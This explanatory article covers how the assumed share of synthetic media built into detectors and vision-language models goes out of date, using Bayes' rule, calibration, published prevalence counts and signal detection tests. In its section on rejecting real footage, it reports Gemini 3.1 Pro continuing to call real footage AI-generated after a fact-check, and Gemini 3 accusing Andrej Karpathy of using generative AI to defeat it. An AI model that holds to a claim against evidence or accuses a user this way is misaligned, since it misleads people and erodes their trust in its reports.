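# How AI models' assumptions about the share of synthetic media go out of date, and how to correct them

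## Why an assumption about the share of fakes matters, and how it goes out of date

Synthetic media, or fakes, are images, video or audio that an AI model has wholly or largely generated. Two kinds of AI system try to tell them from real recordings. A detector is a classifier built only for this task, and it usually gives a probability that a file is synthetic. A vision-language model is a general model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Both rely on the file's contents and on an assumption about how common fakes are. This assumption is the prior, the probability assigned to an item being synthetic before anyone examines it. Prevalence is the share of items in a stated population that really are synthetic. If prevalence changes and the prior does not, a system can give the wrong answer even if it analyzes the file correctly.

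On 8 June 2026, people on X and Facebook posted a video of a very large fire, filmed from a moving vehicle, with a caption saying that Iran had destroyed energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated it in *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE, not a recent Iranian attack*. Suppose two people watch the clip before any fact-check exists. Both notice the same oddity, such as smoke that seems to smear as the vehicle goes by, and judge that it is 20 times as common in synthetic clips as in real ones. One of them learned to judge footage when nearly every dramatic clip came from a camera, and assumes that 1% of such clips are synthetic. The other assumes 30%. The first should conclude that the clip is probably real and the second that it is very probably fake, even though they agree about everything on the screen.

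### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is synthetic than if it is real. For the smeared smoke it is 20. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and the same multiplication gives 60 to 7, or about 90%.

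| Prior | Odds before | Odds after (× 20) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.22 | 69% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 8.57 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20.00 | 95% |

The verdict is most sensitive to the assumed share of fakes when that share is low. It flips between 1% and 10%, and two sensible people could easily assume those two figures for the same social media feed.

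Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is −4.60 for the first observer and −0.85 for the second. The evidence adds 3.00 to each, so the gap between them stays at 3.75. The first observer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 850 to become as suspicious as the second becomes with a ratio of 20.

A detector's verdict is evidence of the same kind. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detector's true-positive rate (the share of fakes it flags) divided by its false-positive rate (the share of real items it flags). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to a voter who sees a political recording that has passed a detector. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by 18, and a pass divides them by about 9.5. If 30% of recordings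 are synthetic, one that passes has about a 96% chance of being genuine. In the next step of the example, nine genuine recordings in ten carry a manifest, a signed record of where the file came from. An unsigned recording that passes the same detector then has only a 69% chance of being genuine, because the missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by ten.

Holiday photographs on a phone and war footage from the first hours after an attack contain different shares of fakes, so a prior that suits one will mislead on the other. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats expected prevalence as part of the setting in which anyone verifies a file, alongside what the verifier can inspect and whom the verifier trusts. The paper notes that a forensic signal that survives every recompression can still be useless if it produces too many false positives for the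 prevalence in that setting.

### Calibration, and two ways to lose it

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 17% of the clips it scores at 17% turn out to be synthetic. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, write this as f(X) = P[Y = 1 | f(X)], where f(X) is the model's output for an item X, and Y = 1 means here that the item is synthetic. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gave every clip the overall prevalence would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate synthetic clips from real ones. But calibration lets other people use the scores. According to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), moderation systems escalate content in proportion to a detector's confidence, and verification desks pass or hold a file based on its score. Both treat the probability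 as a degree of trust, so if it has drifted, they will trust content too much or too little.

Drift comes from distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Two kinds matter here and need different remedies.

Label shift is a change in the prevalence of fakes, p(y), while the appearance of real items and of fakes, p(x|y), stays the same. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pandemic, when a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have the disease even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before. The equivalent for synthetic media would be a video generator becoming free, so that there are thirty times as many of its videos as last month but they look the same.

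Class-conditional shift is a change in what the fakes (or the real items) look like, regardless of how common they are. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using CNNSpot, a detector trained on fakes from one early generator, ProGAN. When the researchers ran it on images from StyleGAN2 and Midjourney, the fakes' scores shifted towards "real" and the detector misclassified many of them, for reasons unrelated to the share of fakes.

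Label shift alone is enough to spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a model was trained when 1% of dramatic clips were synthetic, and was perfectly calibrated then. It gives a 17% probability of being synthetic to every clip with evidence as strong as the smeared smoke. If the share of synthetic clips rises to 30%, the model still gives those clips 17%, because neither its weights nor the evidence has changed, but about 90% of them are now fake.

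Sun and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation in which the two classes were overlapping bell curves. They adjusted a classifier on data with 50% positives and moved it to data with 10%. The mean squared gap between stated probability and true frequency was 0.016, or a typical miss of about 13 percentage points. Once they also corrected for the new share, the gap fell to 0.0002. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found the same effect with real networks. They trained one network for each of 30 medical image tasks, then drew test sets in which the most common class was one to ten times as large as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and decision thresholds tuned on balanced data did not transfer to imbalanced data. Only one of 53 published works that used the same datasets explicitly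 mentioned recalibration.

Neither experiment involved fakes. That matters less than it might, because the same arithmetic applies to any subject, but both experiments produced label shift alone, by design. In media, the share of fakes and their appearance tend to change together, because a new generator changes how fakes look and, if it is cheap, how many there are.

### Where a model keeps its prior

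In a detector the prior sits in the make-up of the training set and in the threshold. Yang and colleagues set out the first part. The raw output of a well-trained detector is a log-odds, and it splits into two terms:

output = log(likelihood ratio) + log(share of fakes in training ÷ share of real items in training)

Detectors are usually trained on equal numbers of fake and real images, which makes the second term zero. Anyone who then reads the output as a probability is assuming that half of all images are fake. So a detector's prior is often a by-product of the training design rather than an outdated measurement. In a feed where 1% of images are synthetic, such a detector outputs 95% for an image that has a 17% chance of being fake.

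A detector labels an item fake when its score exceeds a threshold. If it was trained on equal numbers of real and fake items, the default threshold of 0.5 flags everything with a likelihood ratio above 1. If only 1% of items are fake, flagging only those with a ratio above 99 would produce the fewest errors. An operator can therefore raise the threshold to get the effect of a lower prior without changing the model. But the threshold also depends on how serious the operator considers each kind of error. A newsroom that is especially worried about calling a real photograph fake will set a high threshold whatever it believes about prevalence, so it is hard to infer the prior from the threshold.

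Yang and colleagues found that most existing detectors call unfamiliar fakes real far more often than they call real media fake, although a balanced detector should in theory make both errors equally often. They hypothesize that training teaches detectors to look for particular flaws and to answer "real" whenever those flaws are missing. The resulting errors look like those of a detector with a low prior, one that assumes fakes are rare, but they come from class-conditional shift, a change in the fakes themselves. If the new fakes all differ from the old by roughly the same amount, as the researchers assume, both causes shift the detector's score by a constant, so we can't tell from the total shift how much each contributed.

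A vision-language model usually has no such class ratio. Its prior is a default answer learned from web text, from captions nearly always written as if the picture were real, and from later tuning on example conversations. These defaults differ widely. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that, given the same portraits, some models lean heavily towards "AI" and others towards "real".

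Language models' assumptions about the current year provide some evidence of how defaults of this kind form. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in two ways. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and noted the year at which the next verb changed from "was" to "is" or "will". They also asked the models for the year. The verb-tense year came from pre-training, the first and largest phase of learning from text. Across 13 models, it fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average, and in the OLMo2 models it jumped when the second stage of pre-training introduced different text. The stated year settled only during later tuning. The models also used different internal mechanisms for the two, and an instruction in the prompt changed the stated year but hardly affected the verb-tense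 year.

The figure a model quotes when asked how common fakes are and the default it applies when shown a clip may come from different phases of training, and may be out of date by different amounts. The result about calendar years makes this possibility worth taking seriously, but it is not a result about fakes.

### The lag between data and use

Developers collect data up to a cut-off date, then train, test and release a model, which people use for a year or more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, 9 June 2026 as its release date and 9 June 2027 as the earliest date for its retirement. By that earliest retirement date, the model's newest training data will be over 16 months old. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists data to June 2026 and retirement no sooner than September 2027, a span of about 14 months. Developers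 have shortened the wait before release, but the period of use accounts for most of the time between cut-off and retirement.

Most of what models know is even older than these cut-off dates suggest, because a cut-off is the date of the newest training material and most of the material is older. In the pre-training data of OLMo2, which ran to 2023, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had a declared cut-off of January 2025, but the quality of its answers dropped at February 2023 and collapsed at December 2024. OpenAI declared a cut-off of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's reliable knowledge ended around September 2023. A default assumption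 about fakes based on the bulk of such text would reflect years when fakes were rarer and cruder than the cut-off date suggests.

### Accepting fakes and rejecting real footage

A model that relies on an old, low estimate of the share of fakes is likely to accept fakes as real. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking, and logged 39 major errors. More than a dozen entries on its list are fake pictures or videos that at least one chatbot called real, including one of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight and one of Earth seen from the Artemis II mission. The list also includes the opposite error. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and kept saying so after Full Fact had published its article.

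The list cannot show how often either error occurs, because fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims and so gave the chatbots few genuine items. It also does not separate the effect of the prior from other possible causes of error. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims.

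A model can mistake real footage for fake because its knowledge of the world is out of date, as well as because of an exaggerated prior or the use of a balanced detector in a feed that is nearly all real. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles and images. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy as writing, "It accused me of using generative AI to defeat its challenges," and adds that the model listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. This is one anecdote, but the same error can arise whenever a model's training implies that an event has not happened. The model then treats real footage of the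 event as nearly impossible, which makes the likelihood ratio in favour of a fake enormous, and correcting the prior would not help much. The same model can therefore be too suspicious of real pictures of surprising events while accepting fakes of ordinary things too readily.

The clip of the market fire that the two observers were watching was real, but it did not show Tel Aviv. Full Fact traced it to an August 2020 Facebook post with a Nepali caption about a fire in Ajman, and matched the road to Google Street View. People had already shared the same clip as a fire at Dubai's international airport. It is miscaptioned media, meaning real footage that someone presents as showing something it does not. An observer with an excellent prior and a perfect detector would have correctly answered "not synthetic", and a reader could have taken that as confirmation of an attack on Tel Aviv. Gemini's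 wrong answer would have led the same reader to reject the false caption, but also to disbelieve a fire that did happen. For this reason, Jia and colleagues distinguish the origin of a file from the truth of what people say about it. They note that even a valid signed record of a file's history does not establish that the event in the picture occurred.

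## Measuring how much media is synthetic

Of the two people watching the market-fire clip, one assumed that 1% of such clips were synthetic and the other assumed 30%. Either could have found a published figure in support. Counts from 2026 range from 1% to 97%. Much of the spread comes from people counting different things: everything uploaded, everything played, one new user's feed, search results on a subject, or posts that had already drawn a complaint. Detection errors account for some of the rest.

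### Uploads, plays and playlists on one service

The clearest case is in music, where the French streaming service Deezer runs its own detector and publishes several figures from it. Wendel (2026) reports for the company, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive each day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but that they account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also judged up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine streams of AI music could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

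If a track had an oddity that was as strong a sign of AI generation as the smeared smoke, it would be 95% likely to be synthetic if it came from uploads, where the prior is 50%, but only 29% likely if it came from the tracks being played, where the prior is 2%. Part of the gap between uploads and plays exists because Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. On a service without that policy, AI tracks might well make up a higher share of plays.

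*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% is a share of people, and it is compatible with a very low share of tracks. If everyone had 200 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, only 0.42% of tracks would need to be AI to produce that figure.

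All three figures depend on what Deezer's detector recognizes. The company says the detector covers the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio, and is getting better at recognizing unfamiliar ones. Deezer also licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Feeds, searches and complaints

The highest figure for video in a general feed comes from a single account. In May 2026 Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop". *The TikTok AI Slop Report* compares this with Kapwing's earlier test on YouTube Shorts, where 104 of 500 videos (21%) were AI-generated. However, the YouTube data, from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, dates from October 2025, so changes in video generators over the next seven months may explain some of the difference.

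In the TikTok test, "slop" meant videos with obvious AI visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. This definition includes some real footage with a synthetic narrator and excludes fakes good enough to escape notice, so the 59% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of synthetic video. The test also used a single account, as Search Engine Journal points out, so it sampled only one new user's feed. Treating the 500 videos as independent draws would give an interval of about 55% to 63%, but they aren't independent, because TikTok selected them all for the same user.

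Kapwing's other count is more informative. Its staff checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular tags in 20 categories. They classed 57.4% of children's videos as slop, compared with 35.0% in science and education, 33.8% in health, 1.5% in music and 1.3% in fashion. On the tag #cartoonkids, they classed 97 of 100 videos as slop. The gap between children's videos and fashion is 4.6 in log-odds, wider than the 3.75 between the two observers of the fire. A single prior for "TikTok videos" would be badly wrong for both children's videos and fashion.

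Footage of wars, disasters and politics is closer to the concern here, and the best recent evidence on it comes from *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of AI labels under EU law. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using 15 search words about civic risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". They then examined 500 of the posts by hand for deepfakes as the EU defines them, which are generated or manipulated visuals that resemble real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

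The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from risk-related searches (11%) and 32 among the 100 posts from AI-related searches (32%). The combined rate is 15%, but it depends mainly on how many posts from AI-related searches they chose to include. Accounting only for sampling error, the 11% could be between 8% and 14%. The researchers think their counts are probably too low, because they required clear visual signs before classifying anything as generated. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had a platform's AI label.

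This 11% is the closest published figure to a prior for the clip of the fire. An observer who started from it and noticed the smeared smoke would put the probability that the clip is synthetic at about 71%.

The platforms' own labels are a much poorer guide. Among posts from the risk-related searches, 19% were labelled on Instagram, 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes had a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested the platforms by uploading files they had made with ten AI tools. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. This twofold difference in detection is too small to explain the gap between 19% and 1% on its own, but X also doesn't require creators to label their posts, and people who want to deceive can strip out the signals that platforms look for. So we can't tell from the labels how much of the gap between Instagram and X is a real difference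 in the share of fakes.

For still images, the older study *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyzed posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model, to classify about 2.5 million images as AI-generated or not. GPT-4o flagged 12.33% of the images for which it gave a usable answer. It gave no usable answer for 9.5% of the images, so the flagged share of all images would be 11% if it had flagged none of those and 21% if it had flagged all of them. A separate text detector flagged 1.37% of the posts' texts. About 10% of the accounts that shared AI images posted 80% of them, so a user's exposure depended heavily on which accounts they followed.

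*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), the largest recent count, covers writing more than pictures. It describes 43 million posts on nine platforms that people scanned between February and October 2026 with a browser extension from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors. On five of the platforms, from July to October, GPTZero's detector classed 18% of posts as AI rather than "mixed" or "human". The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The overall 18% therefore depends on where the extension's users spend their time. If another tenth of these posts had come from LinkedIn instead of Reddit, it would have been nearly four points higher, even with the same share of AI posts on each platform.

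Other figures cover only posts that have drawn a complaint. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of five years of X posts with Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, in which 11% of the notes referred to AI generation. They also calculated from Instagram's filings in an EU database that 9.31% of its moderation decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic. Neither figure gives the chance that a clip is fake when someone asks a chatbot about it, because people send what they already doubt or hope is true. Those files are the population that matters most for a vision-language model, and only the chatbot's developer can sample them.

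| Population | Date | What counted as synthetic | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks delivered to Deezer | Oct 2026 | Detector finds track fully AI-generated | Over 50% on peak days | Wendel, for Deezer (licenses the detector) |
| Streams on Deezer | Oct 2026 | Same | 1–3% | Same |
| First 500 videos on one new TikTok account | May 2026 | "AI slop", judged by eye | 59% | Kapwing (sells video software) |
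| First 500 Shorts on one new YouTube account | Oct 2025 | AI-generated, judged by eye | 21% | Kapwing |
| Posts from risk-related searches, four platforms | Aug 2026 | Deepfake, judged by trained coders | 11% | Rijsbosch and colleagues (universities) |
| Images in election posts on X | Jul–Sep 2024 | GPT-4o answers "yes" | 12% | Chen and colleagues (university) |
| Posts seen by GPTZero's users, five platforms | Jul–Oct 2026 | Detector classes post as "AI" | 18% | Cui, for GPTZero (sells the detector) |

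### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

A flagged share mixes the fakes that a detector catches with the real items that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a detector flags 18% of posts and catches 80% of fakes. These figures are illustrative and do not describe GPTZero's detector or any other product.

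| False-positive rate | Calculation | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 ÷ 79 | 22% |
| 5% | 13 ÷ 75 | 17% |
| 12% | 6 ÷ 68 | 9% |

The raw count is about right in the middle row only because missed fakes and false alarms happen to cancel out.

A detector's false-positive rate can't be higher than the share of all items it flags, as long as it is more likely to flag a fake than a real item. GPTZero's detector flagged about 5% of posts on Reddit and YouTube, so it wrongly flagged at most about 5% of the human posts there. If its false-positive rate is the same on every platform, the last row of the table cannot apply to it. That assumption is doubtful, because a person's polished LinkedIn post may look more like AI writing than a hasty Reddit reply does.

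The correction also affects the 2024 figure for election images, published as 12%. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI-generated images and 1,200 others, and report an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, so different pairs of error rates can produce the same score. On this half-fake test set, GPT-4o could have scored 0.96 by catching 92% of fakes with no false alarms, which would put the corrected prevalence at 13%. It could also have caught 96% with 4% false alarms, which would put it at 9%, or all of them with about 8% false alarms, which would put it at 4%. The published figure is near the top of that range.

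Even this range assumes that GPT-4o made errors on election posts at the same rate as in the test. The real images in the test came from a general collection of web pictures, and many of the fakes came from forums and galleries devoted to AI art. Political memes and edited posters could easily produce more false alarms. The method is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o is itself a vision-language model whose lean towards "real" or "AI" affects the count. The formula removes this effect only if the error rates were measured on the same kind of images as those being counted.

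New generators cause the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues found that detectors tend to call unfamiliar fakes real, so a true-positive rate measured on last year's fakes may be far too high. If the detector in the middle row of the table now catches only 40% of fakes but still flags 18% of posts, the corrected prevalence is 13 ÷ 35, or 37%. The number of fakes can therefore double while the flagged share stays the same.

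Scanning more posts doesn't solve these problems. With ten million scanned posts, the sampling error in the flagged share is a few hundredths of a percentage point. But if the operator measured the 80% true-positive rate on 500 known fakes and the 5% false-positive rate on 500 known real posts, the corrected prevalence has a 95% interval of about 15% to 20%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 1,000 checked posts. A one-point error in the false-positive rate also shifts the result about five times as much as a one-point error in the true-positive rate, because real posts are about five times as common as fakes in this example. When fakes are in the minority, it is therefore better to check mostly real items.

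### Whether the share is rising

Deezer's figures come closest to a proper time series because one company has repeated the same count on the same population. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000 AI tracks a day, more than 34% of deliveries. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* gives a later count of about 75,000 a day, over 44% of deliveries. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the share passed half for the first time in July 2026.

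Dividing the first two counts by their shares gives total deliveries, which rose from roughly 147,000 to 170,000 a day. Tracks that the detector did not flag stayed at about 95,000 to 97,000, so AI music added to the human supply rather than displacing it. The share of new subscribers who already had an AI track in their playlists also rose, from 43% in the report by The Decoder to 57% in October 2026. Deezer improved its detector over the same period, which may explain part of the increase, though probably not most of it.

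No measurement this good seems to exist for video. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the share of posts with an AI label rises steadily with the date of upload. The researchers suggest that people uploaded more AI content, platforms got better at detecting it, or creators labelled more of it, but they cannot separate these explanations. On YouTube, the labelled share jumped for posts from the third quarter of 2026, just after the company introduced a new internal detection system in May. The older posts in the sample are also not a random selection, because they are the ones that the recommendation systems were still showing in August 2026.

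Comparing different studies can even suggest a trend in the wrong direction. The research group AI Forensics found in June 2025 that about 25% of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-generated content. The 2026 figure of 11% is lower, but it comes from different searches on four platforms and counts only content that looks realistic. Rijsbosch and colleagues consider the earlier audits too different in sampling, period, platform and definition to combine. The share of synthetic news footage has very probably risen since 2024, because video generators have become much cheaper and better. But a developer who wants to update a model's prior for war footage needs to know how fast it has risen, which is unknown.

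### The forecast of 90% by 2026

In place of measurements, people have often cited a forecast. *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by the EU's police agency, Europol, says that "experts" estimate that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026. The only source it gives for this estimate is *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick, cited in a footnote without a page number.

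Other versions from around that time are narrower. Reaction's *Seeing is no longer believing* quotes Schick as saying that "some experts" expected 90% of video content to be synthetic by the end of the decade. *We need to talk about data*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), also credits "some experts" with the forecast that 90% of online video would be synthetic within five to seven years. Europol's version extends the claim from video to all online content and sets the date at 2026. Later retellings dropped the hedges. For example, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) says Europol estimated that 90% of content "would" be AI-generated by 2026.

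It isn't clear who the original experts were. Victor Riparbelli, who heads Synthesia, a company that sells AI video, made a similar prediction at the time. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He concedes that the present share is hard to measure, but still expects it to get close to 95% in the coming years.

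Only narrow categories such as #cartoonkids exceed 90%, and no broad count has come near that. The highest counts for a whole service or feed are Kapwing's 59% for one TikTok account and Deezer's figure for peak-day uploads. Axios reports that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, analyzed 65,000 web pages and found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones, then settled at about half of new articles. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of new websites by mid-2025, according to Astrobobo's *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026).

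These counts don't strictly refute the forecast, because "online content" doesn't define a population. It could mean files, bytes or views, and either new material or everything already online. The synthetic share of new material can be much higher than the share of everything online. If an archive with no synthetic items grows by a fifth in a year, and half of the new items are synthetic, only about 8% of the archive is synthetic at the end of that year. Europol also defined synthetic media as anything generated or manipulated using AI, most of it for gaming or to improve services, which is much broader than fake footage. The 90% figure is therefore useless as a prior for a news clip. It probably appears many times in language models' training data, so a model that quotes it when asked how common fakes are may be repeating Europol's sentence.

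### A procedure for measuring prevalence

Anyone who needs a prior for a particular use will usually have to measure it. The steps below use clips of armed conflict on one platform as an example.

1. Define the population. Fix the subject, platform, place and week, and decide whether each upload counts once or in proportion to its views. In the sample of Rijsbosch and colleagues, the median deepfake had 160,000 views and the average was 8 million, so a few clips can dominate a count by views. If the prior is for a chatbot or a verification desk, the population is the files that people send to it.

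2. Draw a sample. With access to the platform's or the chatbot's own records, draw at random. An outsider has to use several accounts in several places, with search words chosen in advance. Save the files immediately, because platforms delete some of them. Within about a month, TikTok had removed three of the deepfakes in the EU study and Instagram one.

3. Run a detector on the whole sample and label a subset by hand. Take the subset at random from both the flagged and the unflagged clips. Two people should judge each clip independently, with "unclear" as a permitted answer, and should consult watermarks and provenance records where these survive. Even trained coders disagree. In the EU study, agreement on the main labels was 0.59 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Record miscaptioned clips separately, since they are real footage.

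4. Correct the count. Suppose that the detector flags 18% of 10,000 clips. The coders check 300 flagged clips and find that 75% are synthetic, then check 300 unflagged clips and find that 4% are. The prevalence is 0.18 × 75% + 0.82 × 4%, or about 17%. This version of the correction needs no error rates from anyone else's test set, so it still works when the fakes have changed, provided that the coders can recognize them.

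5. Give an interval. Here it is about 15% to 19%, before allowing for the coders' own mistakes. If a few accounts posted many of the clips, the true interval is wider, and the calculation should treat accounts, not clips, as the units of the sample. An interval of this width is good enough for most purposes, because the odds at 19% are only a third higher than at 15%, but it would be too wide if fakes were rare.

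6. Repeat the measurement with the same definition and sampling rule. With samples of this size, two estimates have to differ by about three points before the change stands out from sampling error. Keep the old files and run each new version of the detector on them as well, so that an improvement in detection doesn't look like an increase in fakes.

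## Finding out whether a model leans towards "real" or "fake"

To correct a model using the measured share of synthetic media, we also need to know what share the model assumes, and we can't tell this directly from its mistakes. A model may call a fake clip real because it can't detect the flaws, in which case better perception would fix the problem. It may also detect the flaws but need stronger evidence because it treats fakes as rare, in which case it needs a different prior.

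NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested whether three chatbots could recognise AI-generated videos. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the watermarks with a free tool and uploaded the videos to each chatbot. They asked two questions about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot. Grok failed 38 times (95%), ChatGPT 37 times (92.5%) and Gemini 31 times (78%). The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the versions were presumably Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

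These rates are consistent with chatbots assuming everything is real, but the analysts uploaded no real videos, so nobody knows how often the chatbots would have called real news footage AI-generated. Full Fact's list of chatbot errors has much the same gap. NewsGuard also counted refusals to answer as failures, although a refusal doesn't show a lean towards "real". Refusals probably explain only a small part of the result, since the chatbots admitted in only 2.5% to 13% of tests that they could not detect AI content. OpenAI's explanation to NewsGuard was that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

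The test rules out the explanation that the chatbots simply agreed with the user. A chatbot that did so would fail all the "is this real" questions and pass all the "is this AI-generated" ones, for a failure rate of 50%, and all three did much worse. They also changed their answers when the evidence was strong enough. With the Sora watermark left in place, the failure rate fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini.

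### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well an observer tells two things apart from which answer the observer favours. It needs the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, which it calls hits and false alarms. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

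d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) ÷ 2

The sensitivity d' is zero when an observer flags fakes and real items at the same rate, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion c is zero when the observer makes both kinds of error at the same rate, positive when the observer leans towards "real", and negative when the observer leans towards "fake".

Gemini's result in the Sora test amounts to a hit rate of 22.5%, which is compatible with very different abilities to tell real clips from fake ones. If Gemini would also have flagged 22.5% of real clips, its d' is 0 and its answers don't depend on whether a clip is real. If it would have flagged only 1% of real clips, its d' is 1.6 and its c is 1.5, which describes a fairly capable observer with a strong lean towards "real".

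### Real crisis footage as a control

The best test that includes the missing controls uses footage of crises and other public events, the kind that matters most here. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. They gave the first frame and a description of each clip to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. They saved real and fake clips with the same video codec so that the file format would not reveal which were fake. In June and July 2026, they showed 16 frames from each clip to ten general vision-language models.

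When asked for a plain verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 4.4% of the fakes and 0.8% of the real clips, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 54.4% of the fakes and 27.6% of the real clips. These rates give a d' of 0.70 for GPT-5.5 and 0.71 for Gemini, so the two models separate real from fake about equally well. Their values of c are much further apart, at 2.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Gemini, which means that nearly all the difference between the models lies in how much evidence each needs before it answers "fake".

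A second measurement supports this. The researchers also asked the models for a rating from 0 to 100 and calculated the AUC, the probability that a fake gets a higher rating than a real clip. Random ratings would give an AUC of 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 62.1% and Gemini 63.6%, so GPT-5.5's ratings contained information that was missing from its verdicts.

BusterX++, a vision-language model that its developers tuned to detect AI video, flagged about 6% of the fakes, much like GPT-5.5, but it also flagged about 6% of the real clips. Its d' is therefore close to zero, and lowering its threshold would only add false alarms. Seven conventional detectors were little better, with average AUCs of 44% to 57% depending on the generator. Correcting the prior, or changing the threshold in any other way, would not make any of these systems useful on this footage.

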